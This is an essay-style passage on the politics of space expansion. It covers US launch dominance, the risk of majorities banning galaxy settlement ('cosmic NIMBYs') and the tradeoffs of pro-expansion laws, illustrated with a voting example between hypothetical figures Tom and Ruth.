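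A country's advantages could affect the terms of a compromise even if it never uses them. In a Forethought podcast episode, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but not use it. The lead could still influence an agreement with China, because each side's share in a bargain tends to depend on its odds of winning a fight.

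### When a majority forbids what a minority values most

Spreading power widely doesn't protect minorities from being outvoted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this danger to the bans most rich countries have on MDMA and psychedelics, which some people value a great deal but most don't. A majority could similarly ban the best use of a galaxy because it seems strange, or because voters want to show loyalty to their own group.

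The post *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* describes one such majority. A NIMBY (from "not in my back yard") opposes new housing nearby. Cosmic NIMBYs would try to keep the future small because they think a less crowded universe is better for people who already exist. In both cases the people already there have political power, while most of those who would benefit from growth have none. Would-be residents and developers can at least lobby for new housing, but the people who might live in distant galaxies can't lobby for growth because they don't exist yet.

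Suppose 60 of 100 voters think leaving other galaxies empty would make the future one point better, while the other 40 share Tom's view and would lose almost 100 points each. A ban on settling those galaxies passes 60 to 40, although its supporters gain very little. If Tom's side could trade for permission instead, they would only have to offer each opponent something worth more than one point.

It is unclear whether many people would want the ban for selfish reasons. A reader of the post pointed out that the Milky Way alone has enough stars to give everyone alive their own solar system, and that other galaxies are too distant to be of much personal use. The reader thought a taste for a clean, untouched universe was a more likely motive. Larger societies may also benefit their existing members through better art, faster science and more varied ways to live. The post's author agreed that aesthetic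 motives might matter more, but still thought people might prefer not to share the universe with vast numbers of others.

Tom's loss from a ban depends mainly on whether it lasts, since he loses very little by waiting but practically everything if the ban is permanent. According to the post, later generations could always change their minds, so the loss would build up gradually rather than all at once.

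The post suggests supporting space laws that favour expansion before expansion begins, since ideas from early European colonial times arguably still influence maritime law. It also suggests building a larger community of people who care about the long-term future. Preventing extinction will attract support anyway because it protects people alive now, but fewer people will campaign for a large future. One commenter worried that efforts to slow AI could create lasting norms against growth. The author thought the dangers of AI probably outweighed this concern, but agreed that such campaigns should target only the most advanced AI models.

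Laws that favour expansion are also risky. If the fastest settlers get the most galaxies, groups that sacrifice everything else for speed could crowd out the rest, leaving an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A single authority could prevent this race by coordinating expansion, but it would be another concentration of power.

Tom could instead ask for a guarantee that majorities will never interfere with what he does in his own galaxies. Ruth can't safely agree to that without an exception for cruelty, because other owners would have the same freedom. But once an exception exists, cosmic NIMBYs can argue that settling a galaxy is also a terrible wrong. Making them pay Tom for the galaxies he leaves empty would show how much they mind, but it would also reward anyone who planned something awful just to be paid to stop.
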